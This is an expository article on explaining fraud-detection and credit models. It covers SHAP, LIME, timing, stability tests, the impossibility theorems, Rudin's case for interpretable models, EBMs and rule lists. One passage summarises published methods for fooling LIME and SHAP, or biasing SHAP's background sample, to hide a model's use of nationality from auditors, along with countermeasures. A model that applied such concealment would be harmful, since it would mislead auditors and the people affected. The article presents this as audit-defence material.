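Showing only six of 111 features leaves out the other 105, whose combined effect can be large. Suppose the average score is 0.20 and the top six features add 0.45, so an analyst who adds them up expects a score of 0.65. If each of the other 105 features lowers the score by 0.002, the actual score is 0.44. The analyst sees six red reasons and none of the evidence in the customer's favour, because that evidence is spread across many small effects. A seventh line, "all other features: −0.21", would easily fix this.

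Listing only the top six features can also hide a strong reason that is split across several features. If the sixth feature on the list contributes +0.06, and the age of the device, the age of the browser cookie and the number of logins from the device contribute +0.05 each, none of the three appears, even though together they contribute +0.15. The software could report such features as a group, as in a feature ranking. This would also prevent features that reflect nearly the same fact from filling all six lines.

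### How long an explanation takes

A payment system that must approve or decline while the customer waits has milliseconds to produce the score and any explanation that goes with it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the time limits in production risk systems as "millisecond-level". For alerts in a review queue, the explanation only has to be ready when an analyst opens the case.

Psychoula and colleagues timed LIME and a general version of SHAP that ignores the structure of the trees. The table compares their results for a boosted ensemble of 100 trees with the TreeSHAP result from Lundberg and colleagues. The machines differed, so only the large gaps mean much:

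| Method | Time per explanation | Explanations in 24 hours, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, 1,000 trees | 0.08 seconds | about 1,080,000 |
| LIME, 100 trees | 5.2 seconds | about 16,600 |
| General SHAP, 600 background cases, 100 trees | 120 seconds | 720 |
| General SHAP, 4,000 background cases, 100 trees | 242 seconds | about 360 |

A team that reviews 200 orders a day could run even the slowest of these overnight, but not for orders that an analyst has to review within minutes. TreeSHAP is fast enough for almost any review queue, but even 0.08 seconds may be too slow for a live payment. A firm can use fewer or shallower trees, or explain only the orders it stops. At the retailer, less than a fifth of orders go to analysts or are rejected automatically. *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* also mentions versions of the Shapley calculation that run on graphics processors.

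Another approach is to train a separate neural network to predict the Shapley values, as FastSHAP does. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues built a similar network for their comparison. The network trains on many cases and random sets of known features, and learns to produce shares that fit v and add up to the difference between the case's score and the average. Most of the computation happens during training, so explaining a new case takes a single pass through the network.

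The networks add a second layer of approximation, since one model now estimates an explanation of another. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked their networks against slow, high-precision calculations. With interventional values, the networks and the calculations agreed on the most important feature 80% of the time and shared, on average, 86% of the top five. With conditional values, the figures were 63% and 78%. If the top feature becomes the first reason code, roughly one alert in five would start with a different reason under the interventional definition, and more than one in three under the conditional one. A firm could use the network for live payments, where it needs a fast answer, and run TreeSHAP afterwards for any case that reaches an analyst or an audit file.

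## Testing whether an alert's explanation can be relied on

An analyst can't tell from a reason code alone whether it describes the model correctly, and researchers often don't check. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, cite a review in which more than 80% of papers on explaining fraud models judged the quality of explanations by the model's predictive performance. A firm needs to test the explanations themselves. It can run most of these tests on stored alerts before any analyst sees a reason code, although explanations that pass may still not improve anyone's decisions.

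### Comparing methods on the same alerts

An easy test is to explain the same alerts with two methods and count the features that their lists share. Jesus and colleagues did this with the top six of the retailer's 111 features:

| Pair of lists | Average overlap | Shared features out of six |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 53.0% | 3.2 |
| LIME and SHAP | 41.0% | 2.5 |
| LIME and TreeInterpreter | 23.5% | 1.4 |
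| Two random lists | 5.4% | 0.3 |

All three pairs agree far more than they would by chance. But if an analyst's software switched from LIME to TreeInterpreter, four or five of the six reasons shown for a typical order would change.

Overlap above chance is also easy to achieve, because some features appear in nearly every list. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features across all its explanations, and its most common feature appeared in 89.7% of them. SHAP used 89 features and TreeInterpreter 107, and TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45.3% of its explanations. Two methods that picked six features at random from the same 34 would overlap by about 18%. A fairer baseline would be the overlap between SHAP's list for one order and TreeInterpreter's list for a different order. If that is nearly as high as their overlap on the same order, the methods agree about which features usually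 matter but not about the order in question.

Two lists can also share features but rank them differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which studied a credit-risk model with 17 features, SHAP and LIME produced largely the same set of top features. But LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP, and SHAP's top feature ranked third under LIME. A firm that gives customers only the main reason would therefore give a different reason depending on which method it used.

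To check explanations, Psychoula and colleagues took as the truth the ten most important features of a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature. For one fraudulent payment, LIME's top ten included seven of these features and SHAP's included eight, but ten random picks from their 24 features would include about four. A forest trained on the same data may also rely on different features than the regression does, so a faithful explanation of the forest could fail this test.

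Comparing the lists doesn't show which of them are right, since two methods can agree and both be wrong. SHAP and TreeInterpreter may overlap most partly because both calculate their numbers from the structure of the trees. A more direct test is to replace the listed features with values from past orders and score the order again. Suppose an order scores 0.80, and replacing SHAP's six features lowers the score to 0.30, while replacing LIME's six lowers it only to 0.70. SHAP's list accounts for more of the score. Researchers call this drop comprehensiveness. To test sufficiency, they replace the other 105 features instead and check whether the score stays near 0.80.

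Uddin and Aziz used both measures on public fraud data, with the top 5, 10 and 15 features. With five features, explanations of a neural network that reads payments in sequence did almost no better than random. A weakness of the measures is that the result depends on the replacement values, so a test that fills in values from random past orders favours Shapley values computed the same way. Uddin and Aziz also cite a finding that widely used measures of this kind can differ from their expected values by about 30%.

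### Running the same method twice

A firm can also explain the same alert several times with the same model and method, and check whether the explanations agree. LIME may fail this test because it alters copies of the case at random. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two measures of this agreement and applies them to credit risk. One measures whether repeated runs pick the same features, and the other whether they give those features similar coefficients. Fixing the random seed, as Jesus and colleagues did, makes LIME's output repeatable, but doesn't show whether a different seed would change the explanation.

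Versions of SHAP that rely on sampling have the same problem. In the retailer's two-question tree, the new device and the large amount each have a share of +0.30 for a $900 order. Suppose the program estimates these shares from 100 background orders, of which 54 happen to be large, 46 come from new devices, and 25 are both. The device then gets +0.33 and the amount +0.27. Another sample could easily reverse the two, changing the first reason on the analyst's screen even though the shares barely move.

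Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found this pattern in data on credit, income and diabetes. They explained each case five times with KernelSHAP, drawing 100 new background cases each time. By their measure, the sizes of the shares changed little between runs. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, however, the leading feature differed between two runs on the same neural network 42.9% of the time. On two much smaller datasets, the most common leading feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. The explanations could be unstable even when the model's score was confident. When every feature has a small share, tiny fluctuations can change their order.

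As one remedy, the researchers tested replacing the background cases with a few cluster centres. This made the explanations consistent across runs, but they still differed from an explanation that used all the training data. For a single decision tree, the top three features differed from that reference by more than the researchers' threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with randomly drawn backgrounds. An explanation can therefore be repeatable and still differ from the one the firm meant to compute.

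TreeSHAP passes this test because it calculates exact values and returns the same shares whenever the model, case and background stay the same. If a tree model's explanations change between runs, someone has probably redrawn the background sample. A firm that replaces its trees with a neural network usually loses this exactness.

### Retraining on resampled data

The retraining check for a single tree also works for an ensemble. A firm can train the model 25 times on different samples of past cases, explain the same alerts with each version, and compare the explanations.

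Rare outcomes make explanations less stable. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, made defaults progressively rarer in UK mortgage data from 2016 to 2020, and SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable. Two public credit datasets gave similar results.

In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) extended the test to four credit datasets and four kinds of model, including random forests and XGBoost. They varied the share of defaults in the training data from 1% to 30%, trained each model 25 times at each level, and explained the same 300 loans each time. One of their measures divides the standard deviation of a feature's importance by the mean importance. If a feature's importance is 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in three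 versions of the model, the result is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. The other is based on the variance of a feature's rank. A feature that ranks first, second and sixth has a variance of 7, compared with 0 for one that always ranks third.

The importance values varied most when defaults made up only 1% or 3% of the training data. The rankings mostly followed the same pattern, but on two of the four datasets SHAP's rankings didn't become steadily less stable as defaults grew rarer. On another dataset, the values also became less stable when the researchers raised the share of defaults from the original 6.74% to 25% or more.

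The experiment kept the size of the training set constant, so lowering the share of defaults also lowered their number. In the smallest dataset, which has 1,000 loans, a 1% share would leave only about seven defaults to learn from. Fraud can be much rarer than 1%, but a card issuer with a fraud rate of 0.2% and ten million payments still has 20,000 frauds. The credit results can't show whether its explanations would be as unstable as those of a model trained on seven defaults, so the issuer would have to run the test on its own data.

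Ballegeer and colleagues also found that models trained to minimise financial losses had less stable explanations than ordinary models at every default rate. A fraud team might consider such a model because a $5,000 fraud costs more than a $50 one, but *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) suggests that the team may not need it. With the total weight on fraud held constant, giving larger frauds more weight in training added little. The paper found that multiplying the score by the amount afterwards was a more direct way to recover the most money from a fixed number of reviews. This doesn't change the model or the explanation of its score, but the analyst would still need to know that the amount helped put the transaction in the queue.

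Much better results on fraud data can come from an easier test. Uddin and Aziz studied 590,540 online card payments from the IEEE-CIS dataset and measured how closely 30 feature rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical). XGBoost with TreeSHAP scored 0.99, against 0.50 for the sequence-reading neural network, and they conclude that the XGBoost explanations suit regulatory documentation. However, the 30 rankings came from different subsamples of the test payments, not from 30 retrained models. The 0.99 therefore shows that one model's overall ranking hardly depends on which payments the researchers average over. It doesn't show that the explanation for a particular customer's payment would stay the same after the model is retrained.

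The kind of ensemble may also matter. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations for four kinds of tree ensemble (higher is more stable). Random forests scored highest on data about customer churn, credit and staff turnover. Their lead over LightGBM was wide for credit (0.79 to 0.64) but negligible for churn (0.83 to 0.81).

A fraud team could record how often each alert's first reason stays first across the 25 versions. If "new device" ranks first in 24 of them, the team can print it with some confidence. If it ranks first in nine and "new browser cookie" ranks first in the other 16, a combined reason such as "unfamiliar device or browser" would be safer.

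### Explanations of true and false alerts

Analysts would benefit most from explanations that looked different for real fraud and for false alarms. A firm can test for such a difference by taking past alerts with known outcomes, measuring some property of their explanations, and comparing the two groups.

*Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* compared explanations of true and false alerts on a public dataset of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. It set each model's threshold so that at most 1% of honest payments in a validation sample would trigger an alert. The models caught about 79% to 83% of the fraud, but at best 19% of the alerts were real, so an analyst would see more than four false alarms for every fraud. The study then measured how concentrated each explanation was, meaning the share of the total SHAP values, ignoring plus and minus signs, that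 came from the top three features. The average was about 54% for true alerts and 55% for false ones.

Other properties might separate the groups better than concentration does, but the retailer's tree shows why nobody should expect much. Of the orders over $500 from new devices, 80% are fraudulent, but the fraudulent and honest orders all score 0.80 and have the same explanation, +0.30 for the device and +0.30 for the amount. An attribution divides up the model's score without using whether the order is actually honest. An analyst can tell these orders apart only with information that the model didn't have, for example by calling the customer.

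If a pattern in the attributions separates true alerts from false ones, the fraud team has found a weakness in the model. Attributions depend only on the case's features, the model and the background data, so the features must contain a signal that the model missed. For example, most alerts whose largest attribution comes from a missing account age might be false. The team should then correct how the model handles missing ages rather than train analysts to discount such alerts.

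### Public fraud data with unreadable features

The 54% and 55% figures come from the dataset with the anonymous features V1 to V28. These features were produced by principal component analysis, which replaces the original variables with uncorrelated weighted sums of them. Only the time and amount of each payment keep their meaning. Even if a program correctly calculates that V14 raised a payment's score by 0.20, an analyst can't ask a cardholder about V14, and a customer can't dispute it. Studies that explain fraud on these data test the arithmetic of explanation methods, but they don't produce reasons that a person could use.

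Principal component analysis also makes the arithmetic test easier because it removes correlations between features. Those correlations cause much of the instability in rankings and much of the disagreement between definitions of Shapley values. A method that gives stable results on V1 to V28 could do much worse on a retailer's real features, where the ages of the device, the cookie and the account are correlated.

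Other public datasets have drawbacks too. IEEE-CIS contains 433 features, but for security reasons its providers could not explain all of them. Psychoula and colleagues kept 24 that had some description. De Lima and Pisani used 19, and also tested a dataset of 24 million synthetic payments with 12 features. Synthetic payments can have readable features, but a computer program decided which payments were fraudulent. A good explanation of a model trained on them therefore mostly recovers the program's rules, which may not resemble the tactics of real fraudsters.

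### Explanations that hide a sensitive feature

The tests so far assume that the firm wants accurate explanations. A firm that wanted to conceal its use of nationality could try to build a model whose explanations leave it out. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and KernelSHAP explain a case by scoring many altered copies of it, which often look unlike any real person. A firm can train a model to recognise these copies and score them on harmless features, while scoring real people on nationality. The explanation is based mostly on the copies, so it lists the harmless features.

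This trick targets methods that see only the model's scores. An auditor who has a tree ensemble's file can search it for nationality, so the firm would have to use a proxy or hand over only the explanations.

*Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) shows how to mislead an auditor without changing the model, by manipulating the choice of background cases that SHAP compares each person with. For example, if a benefit model adds 0.10 to the score of every claimant with a certain nationality, and 10% of claimants have it, the interventional Shapley value of nationality for such a claimant is +0.09 with a representative background. If the firm picks a background in which 90% of people have that nationality, the value falls to +0.01, because the claimant no longer differs much from the comparison group. An auditor would notice such an obvious skew,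 but the researchers chose background cases that statistical tests didn't flag. Their method reduced the sensitive feature's share by up to 90%. It also works on tree models, since TreeSHAP's interventional setting needs a background too.

Researchers have proposed making the altered copies resemble real cases, so that a model can't tell them apart. An auditor can guard against a biased background sample by drawing one from the full data and running the calculation independently. The auditor can also test the model without relying on its explanations, by changing only the nationality in real claimants' records and comparing the new scores with the originals, although this wouldn't detect the use of a proxy for nationality.

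### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even a faithful, exact and stable attribution can't answer every question people bring to it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the set of possible models is rich enough, Shapley values can be no better than random guessing at showing how the score would respond to a change in a feature. The result also applies to other methods that have local accuracy and whose shares for a sum of models equal the sum of the shares for each.

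A model with one feature, account age, shows how this can happen. Suppose a third of customers fall into each age group:

| Account age | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 to 3 years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Over 3 years | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Both models have an average score of 0.40, so account age adds 0.10 to the score of a customer with a two-year-old account in either one. As the account gets older, the score will rise to 0.60 in model A and fall to 0.10 in model B. A customer who learns only that account age added 0.10 can't tell whether waiting will help.

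The +0.10 correctly measures how far the score lies from the average, and the theorem doesn't show otherwise. The theorem concerns what a reader can be sure of when many different models are possible, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead in most real models. It matters less if the firm restricts the model, for example by training it so that an older account can never raise the score. Model A is then impossible, and the customer knows from the restriction, not the attribution, which way the score will move. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and testing the model directly. With a tree ensemble, a program can score the order again at several account ages in a fraction of a second.

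Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason for the output. They construct models in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero.

A small fraud model can do the same. Suppose it scores every gift-card order 0.20, and credit-card orders 0.10 up to $500 and 0.50 above that. Half of all orders use gift cards, half are over $500, and payment method and amount are independent, so the average score is 0.25. For a $40 gift-card order, the gift card alone guarantees the score of 0.20, whatever the amount. But the Shapley value of the payment method is 0 and that of the amount is −0.05. If the payment method becomes known first, it lowers the expected score by 0.05 and the amount then changes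 nothing. If the amount becomes known first, it lowers the expected score by 0.10 and the payment method then raises it by 0.05. The Shapley value averages these two cases, so the payment method's effects cancel out.

Defenders of Shapley values can fairly reply that this is the correct answer to a different question, since a small amount does lower the expected score while the payment method is still unknown. But that is a poor defence of using the value as a reason code, because an analyst who reads "small order (green)" will think the amount affected this order's score.

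Marques-Silva and colleagues have since proposed keeping Shapley's formula but changing v, the quantity it divides. In one version, v is 1 if the known facts guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. For the gift-card order, the payment method then gets the whole share and the amount gets nothing. Like other exact reasons for ensembles, these values take a lot of computing, so a firm with a large ensemble may not be able to compute them for every alert. It can always rescore the order with a different amount, though, and drop the amount as a reason if nothing changes.

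## Using a model simple enough to read whole

A firm that scores orders with a small tree has no separate explanation to test, because the tree is the explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models like this for any decision that deeply affects people's lives. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Her argument applies most clearly to models that can stop someone's benefits. A declined card payment usually does less harm, although a firm may have other reasons to want a readable model.

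### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that a model need not be complex to be accurate. When data come as a table of meaningful features, as fraud data usually do, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and training again. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but an interpretable model performed just as well and won a prize.

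Rudin's theoretical reason for expecting an accurate simple model to exist is the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the data about equally well. When that happens, at least one of them is probably simple. The effect also makes the instability of single trees an advantage, because experts can choose the most sensible of several equally accurate trees.

Rudin's next premise is that explanations of black boxes are unfaithful. She argues that if an explanation always matched the model, the firm could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its reader can't tell when. It can also match the model's output for the wrong reason. The newsroom ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that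 COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on facts correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

Even an accurate explanation can leave out too much. Rudin's example is a heatmap showing which parts of a photo a neural network used. The heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "flute". Feature attributions also leave out too much when a score needs two facts at once, as in the retailer's two-question tree.

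Black-box models also make it hard to account for outside information. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it correctly. Similarly, when a customer confirms by phone that they bought a new device, a fraud analyst has to work out how much of the score to disregard.

Finally, complicated systems give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistyped 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. When a black box comes with an explanation model, staff have two models to troubleshoot.

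Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the black box.

### Replies to Rudin

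The premise about faithfulness is weaker for trees than for other black boxes. TreeSHAP calculates exact shares of the score under a stated definition rather than building an approximate copy of the ensemble, so the warning about 90% agreement doesn't apply. But the shares don't show how the score would change if an input changed. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions", a term that fits attributions well.

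*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations of single cases can serve a different purpose from an overview of the model, by revealing unusual cases and suggesting hypotheses to test. The paper recommends validating post-hoc explanation methods systematically instead of abandoning them. A fraud team could do this by removing the supposed main reason for an order's score and rescoring the order.

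Readable models don't always seem clearer to people, either. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes user studies by Herm and colleagues in which people perceived a neural network with SHAP explanations as explainable. It also cites Bell and colleagues, who found that interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes in two areas of public policy. The first result is weak evidence against Rudin, because people can feel they understand a model when they don't.

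A firm may need to keep even a three-line fraud model secret from the public, though it can still show the model to analysts and auditors. A fraudster who learns that the retailer reviews orders over $500 can place two orders for $450 instead. Rudin says that if people can game a published model, its designers probably built it badly, since people who raise their score on a good credit model should actually become more creditworthy. That reasoning doesn't apply here, because splitting the order doesn't make it less fraudulent.

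### Small models found by exact search

An ordinary tree-growing program chooses the best next question and never reconsiders it, which can produce a larger tree than necessary. Exact search compares whole models. In Rudin's formulation, it finds the model f that minimises

(share of training cases that f misclassifies) + λ × (size of f).

The size can be the number of leaves or rules. With a size penalty of λ = 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it removes errors on at least 1% of cases. This setting would fail for fraud if, for example, 0.5% of orders were fraudulent. Approving everything would be wrong only 0.5% of the time, so no rule could remove enough errors to justify adding it, and the best model would have no rules. A fraud team would have to use a much smaller λ or give missed frauds much more weight than other errors.

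CORELS, a program that Rudin helped develop, searches for the best rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the first match decides. For reoffending in Broward County, Florida, it predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

1. male and 18 to 20 years old;
2. 21 to 23 years old with two or three prior offences;
3. of any age with more than three priors.

The rule list that CORELS found predicts no arrest when none of its rules apply. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, and the search took less than a minute. CORELS also proves that no other list scores better on the formula it optimizes. If the list performs poorly, a longer search won't help, and the team needs a different kind of model or better features.

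RiskSLIM, a related program, produces a points table. One of its models predicts reoffending from five yes/no items worth 1 or −1 point each. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, and a total of 2 means 73.1%. An analyst could add up the points without a computer. However, finding the best table exactly is computationally hard in the worst case, and RiskSLIM works quickly only with a moderate number of features.

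### Making an ensemble shorter

Another approach is to train a large ensemble and keep its most useful rules. RuleFit does this by treating every path through the trees as a yes/no feature and fitting a linear model that gives most of them a weight of zero. The rules it keeps can still be long. Liu and colleagues' method controls both the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. In their household income example, ten rules explained 50% of the variation, compared with 55% for the full ensemble and 28% for the small tree. The survey had only 4,000 respondents and the outcome was numerical, so the result may not carry over to rare fraud.

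*RIFF* (Martins, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for detecting fraud, designed at Feedzai, a fraud detection software company. Each leaf of a trained tree becomes a candidate rule. The program picks the rule with the highest share of fraud among the orders it matches, removes those orders, and repeats with the rest. It stops when the rules together flag a set share of honest orders, such as 1%. An order is flagged if any rule matches, so an analyst needs to read only the rule that matched, even if the list is long.

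These methods fit or select their rules using real outcomes, so the result is a new model that can replace the old one. A single tree can also stand in for the ensemble. One way is to have a program rebuild the ensemble exactly as one tree, which is possible because an ensemble has a finite number of thresholds and therefore a finite number of possible scores. The resulting tree can be enormous. If ten one-question trees test ten different features and contribute different amounts, each of the 1,024 combinations of answers can have its own score, in which case the single tree needs 1,024 leaves instead of the ensemble's 20. Fewer leaves may be enough if the tree only has to match the ensemble's decisions and not its scores.

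The easier way is to train a small tree to imitate the ensemble. The program scores many cases with the ensemble and grows the tree to predict those scores instead of the real outcomes. The team then measures fidelity, which is how well the tree matches the ensemble on new cases. For scores, this can be an R². For decisions, it is usually the percentage of cases on which the two agree.

The percentage of orders on which a simple tree and the ensemble agree is misleading when alerts are rare. Suppose the ensemble flags 1,000 of 100,000 orders. A tree that flags nothing agrees with it 99% of the time. A tree that flags 800 orders, including 500 that the ensemble flagged, agrees 99.2% of the time but misses half of the ensemble's alerts. A fraud team should therefore measure agreement on the flagged orders separately. Even high agreement on those orders wouldn't show that the two models use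 the same features, as the COMPAS dispute illustrates.

If the firm lets the imitation tree make the decisions, fidelity no longer matters and the team should test the tree against real fraud.

### Explainable boosting machines and monotonic constraints

An explainable boosting machine (EBM), the kind of model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications, keeps boosting but restricts what each tree can do. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its formula:

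g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for fraud is its probability, and g converts it to log-odds. β₀ is a starting value, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. In training, each small tree may use only one feature. The program cycles through the features thousands of times, making a tiny correction with each tree. All the trees for one feature, such as account age, add up to one curve, so nobody has to read them individually. The program also adds surfaces for the pairs that improve the predictions most.

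Suppose the curve for account age at a retailer looks like this:

| Account age | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Under 1 day | +1.6 |
| 1 to 30 days | +0.9 |
| 31 to 90 days | +0.1 |
| 91 to 100 days | +0.8 |
| Over 100 days | −0.7 |

The model gives an account under a day old 2.3 more log-odds of fraud than one over 100 days old, so its odds of fraud are about ten times as high if everything else is equal (e^2.3 ≈ 10). The bump at 91 to 100 days needs checking. It may be noise from a few cases, or fraudsters may be waiting for a 90-day check on new accounts to expire. The auditor can see this pattern in the table, whereas an ordinary ensemble would scatter it over many trees. If it is noise, the team can correct the table by hand.

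To score an order, the program looks up the amount for each feature's value and adds these amounts to β₀. If β₀ is −4, the account is under a day old (+1.6), the device is new (+1.0) and the order is large (+0.7), the total is −0.7 and the score is 0.33. A pair term of +1.2 for large orders from new devices would raise the score to 0.62. An analyst can see these amounts as bars, as with SHAP, but these bars show the model's own calculation and need no background sample.

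Reading one curve alone can still mislead. If account age and device age usually rise together, training can split their shared effect between two curves, making each feature look less important than the underlying fact they both reflect. The model also can't fully represent an effect that depends on three features together.

A monotonic constraint is a smaller change to an ordinary ensemble. It can, for example, prevent the score from rising as an account gets older. When a split on account age gives the younger side a value of 0.5 and the older side 0.1, the program can require every later leaf on the younger side to stay above the midpoint of 0.3 and every later leaf on the older side to stay below it. It also rejects splits that would give the older side a higher score. If every tree obeys the rule, so does their sum. The ensemble remains too large to read, but an auditor knows that the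 rule holds for every customer. In the example above, however, the constraint would erase the bump at 91 to 100 days, even if it came from real fraud.

The methods differ in whether they change the model that makes the decision:

| Method | What produces the score | What the team should test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for a small tree or rule list | The small model | Accuracy on new cases |
| Extracted rules | The rules, if the firm deploys them | Accuracy on new cases |
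| Exactly rebuilt tree | Either one, since they match | Whether anyone can read it |
| Imitation tree | Still the ensemble | Fidelity, especially on alerts |
| EBM | The EBM | Accuracy on new cases |
| Monotonic constraint | A constrained ensemble | Accuracy, and whether the constraint is true |

### What simplicity costs in fraud detection

Some results on fraud support Rudin. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* compared models on the public card dataset, allowing each to flag about 1% of honest payments. Recall (the share of fraud caught) ranged only from about 0.79 to 0.83, a difference of fewer than 20 cases, since the whole dataset contains 492 frauds. The random forest had the highest recall, but logistic regression had the highest precision (the share of alerts that are real fraud).

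Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, compared models on the same data using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random fraud above a random honest payment. With 18 features, the EBM scored 0.983, XGBoost 0.977 and a single tree 0.924. At the thresholds they used, the EBM caught 76.3% of fraud and XGBoost 82.2%, but the EBM raised fewer false alarms: 91.7% of the payments it flagged were fraud, against 80.6% for XGBoost. The comparison gave the EBM an advantage, because the researchers had used it to choose the 18 features.

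The gap is wider on IEEE-CIS, which has far more fraud cases. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Han and Wu, 2026) tested models on 118,108 payments, 4,132 of them fraudulent. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.833 and LightGBM 0.934. At the thresholds Han and Wu chose, logistic regression caught about 1,495 frauds with 3,730 alerts, and LightGBM caught about 2,326 with 3,500 alerts. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) found a similar gap on this dataset, with AUCs of 0.860 and 0.949.

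Han and Wu put logistic regression at a disadvantage by replacing categories such as email domains with arbitrary numbers, which a linear model treats as quantities. Preparing the features carefully, as Rudin recommends, might narrow the gap. But a logistic regression with 218 features isn't easy to read either.

Martins and colleagues come closest to a real decision, with 3.5 million transactions from a company, 7% of them fraudulent. They also used Bank Account Fraud, a synthetic dataset of a million account applications. The table shows recall when each model flags 1% of honest cases:

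| Model | Bank Account Fraud | Company transactions |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.252 | 0.531 |
| FIGS (a few small trees added together) | 0.210 | 0.394 |
| Rules extracted from one tree | 0.184 | 0.362 |
| Single tree | 0.160 | 0.315 |
| Rules that experts tuned by hand | – | 0.158 |

Suppose a retailer receives a million orders a year, 10,000 of them fraudulent, with an average value of $200. If the company's figures applied, LightGBM would flag 5,310 frauds and FIGS 3,940, and each would also flag 9,900 honest orders. Amarasinghe and colleagues set the cost of an approved fraud at three times the order value. At that rate, the 1,370 additional frauds missed by FIGS would cost the retailer $822,000 a year.

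Analysts could make up this difference only if they decided much better with the readable model. If they recognised every fraud that FIGS flagged, they would stop 3,940. They would stop as many with LightGBM by recognising 74% of the frauds it flagged. The retailer would therefore need evidence that its analysts currently miss more than a quarter of the fraud in their queue.

More data might narrow the gap, though, because Martins and colleagues grew the small models on samples of the training data. On a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, the extracted rules beat LightGBM at predicting default (0.139 against 0.084). A readable model can also improve on the hand-tuned rules that many institutions still use. One version of the method caught 38.2% of the company's fraud with three or four rules, while the experts' 13 rules caught 15.8%.

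EBMs may lose less accuracy than small trees or rules. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports average AUCs on 40 datasets of 0.919 for EBMs and 0.917 for both LightGBM and XGBoost, though LightGBM was slightly ahead on the 24 real-world datasets. Neither Han and Wu nor Martins and colleagues tested an EBM, so a retailer would have to train one on its own data to learn how much accuracy it would lose. Rudin's weaker proposal would also require this.

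### When a readable model stops being readable

*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) measures readability by counting the conditions a reviewer would have to read, and proposes a kind of ensemble that keeps the number low. The EBMs in the 40-dataset comparison had an average complexity count of 3,273. The proposed method builds a limited set of features from the raw variables, then grows up to ten shallow trees. Once a tree has used a variable, no later tree may use it, so an auditor checking the effect of account age would have at most one tree to read. Finally, the method discards the trees' leaf values and fits new weights for all the leaves together.

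The results are averages over 12 datasets:

| Model | AUC | Conditions in the whole model (median) | Conditions for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthy's ensemble | 0.830 | 72 (37) | 30 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 (68) | 78 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 (1,034) | 279 |
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 (514) | 29 |

An EBM prediction is as short to read as one from the new ensemble, but the whole EBM can be longer than an XGBoost model. One dataset with 178 features, for which the EBM had 145,155 conditions, accounts for most of the EBM's average number of conditions. The count somewhat exaggerates how hard the model is to read, because a person can take in a smooth curve without reading each step. The datasets were mostly medical and small, none had more than four negative cases for each positive one, and none concerned fraud.

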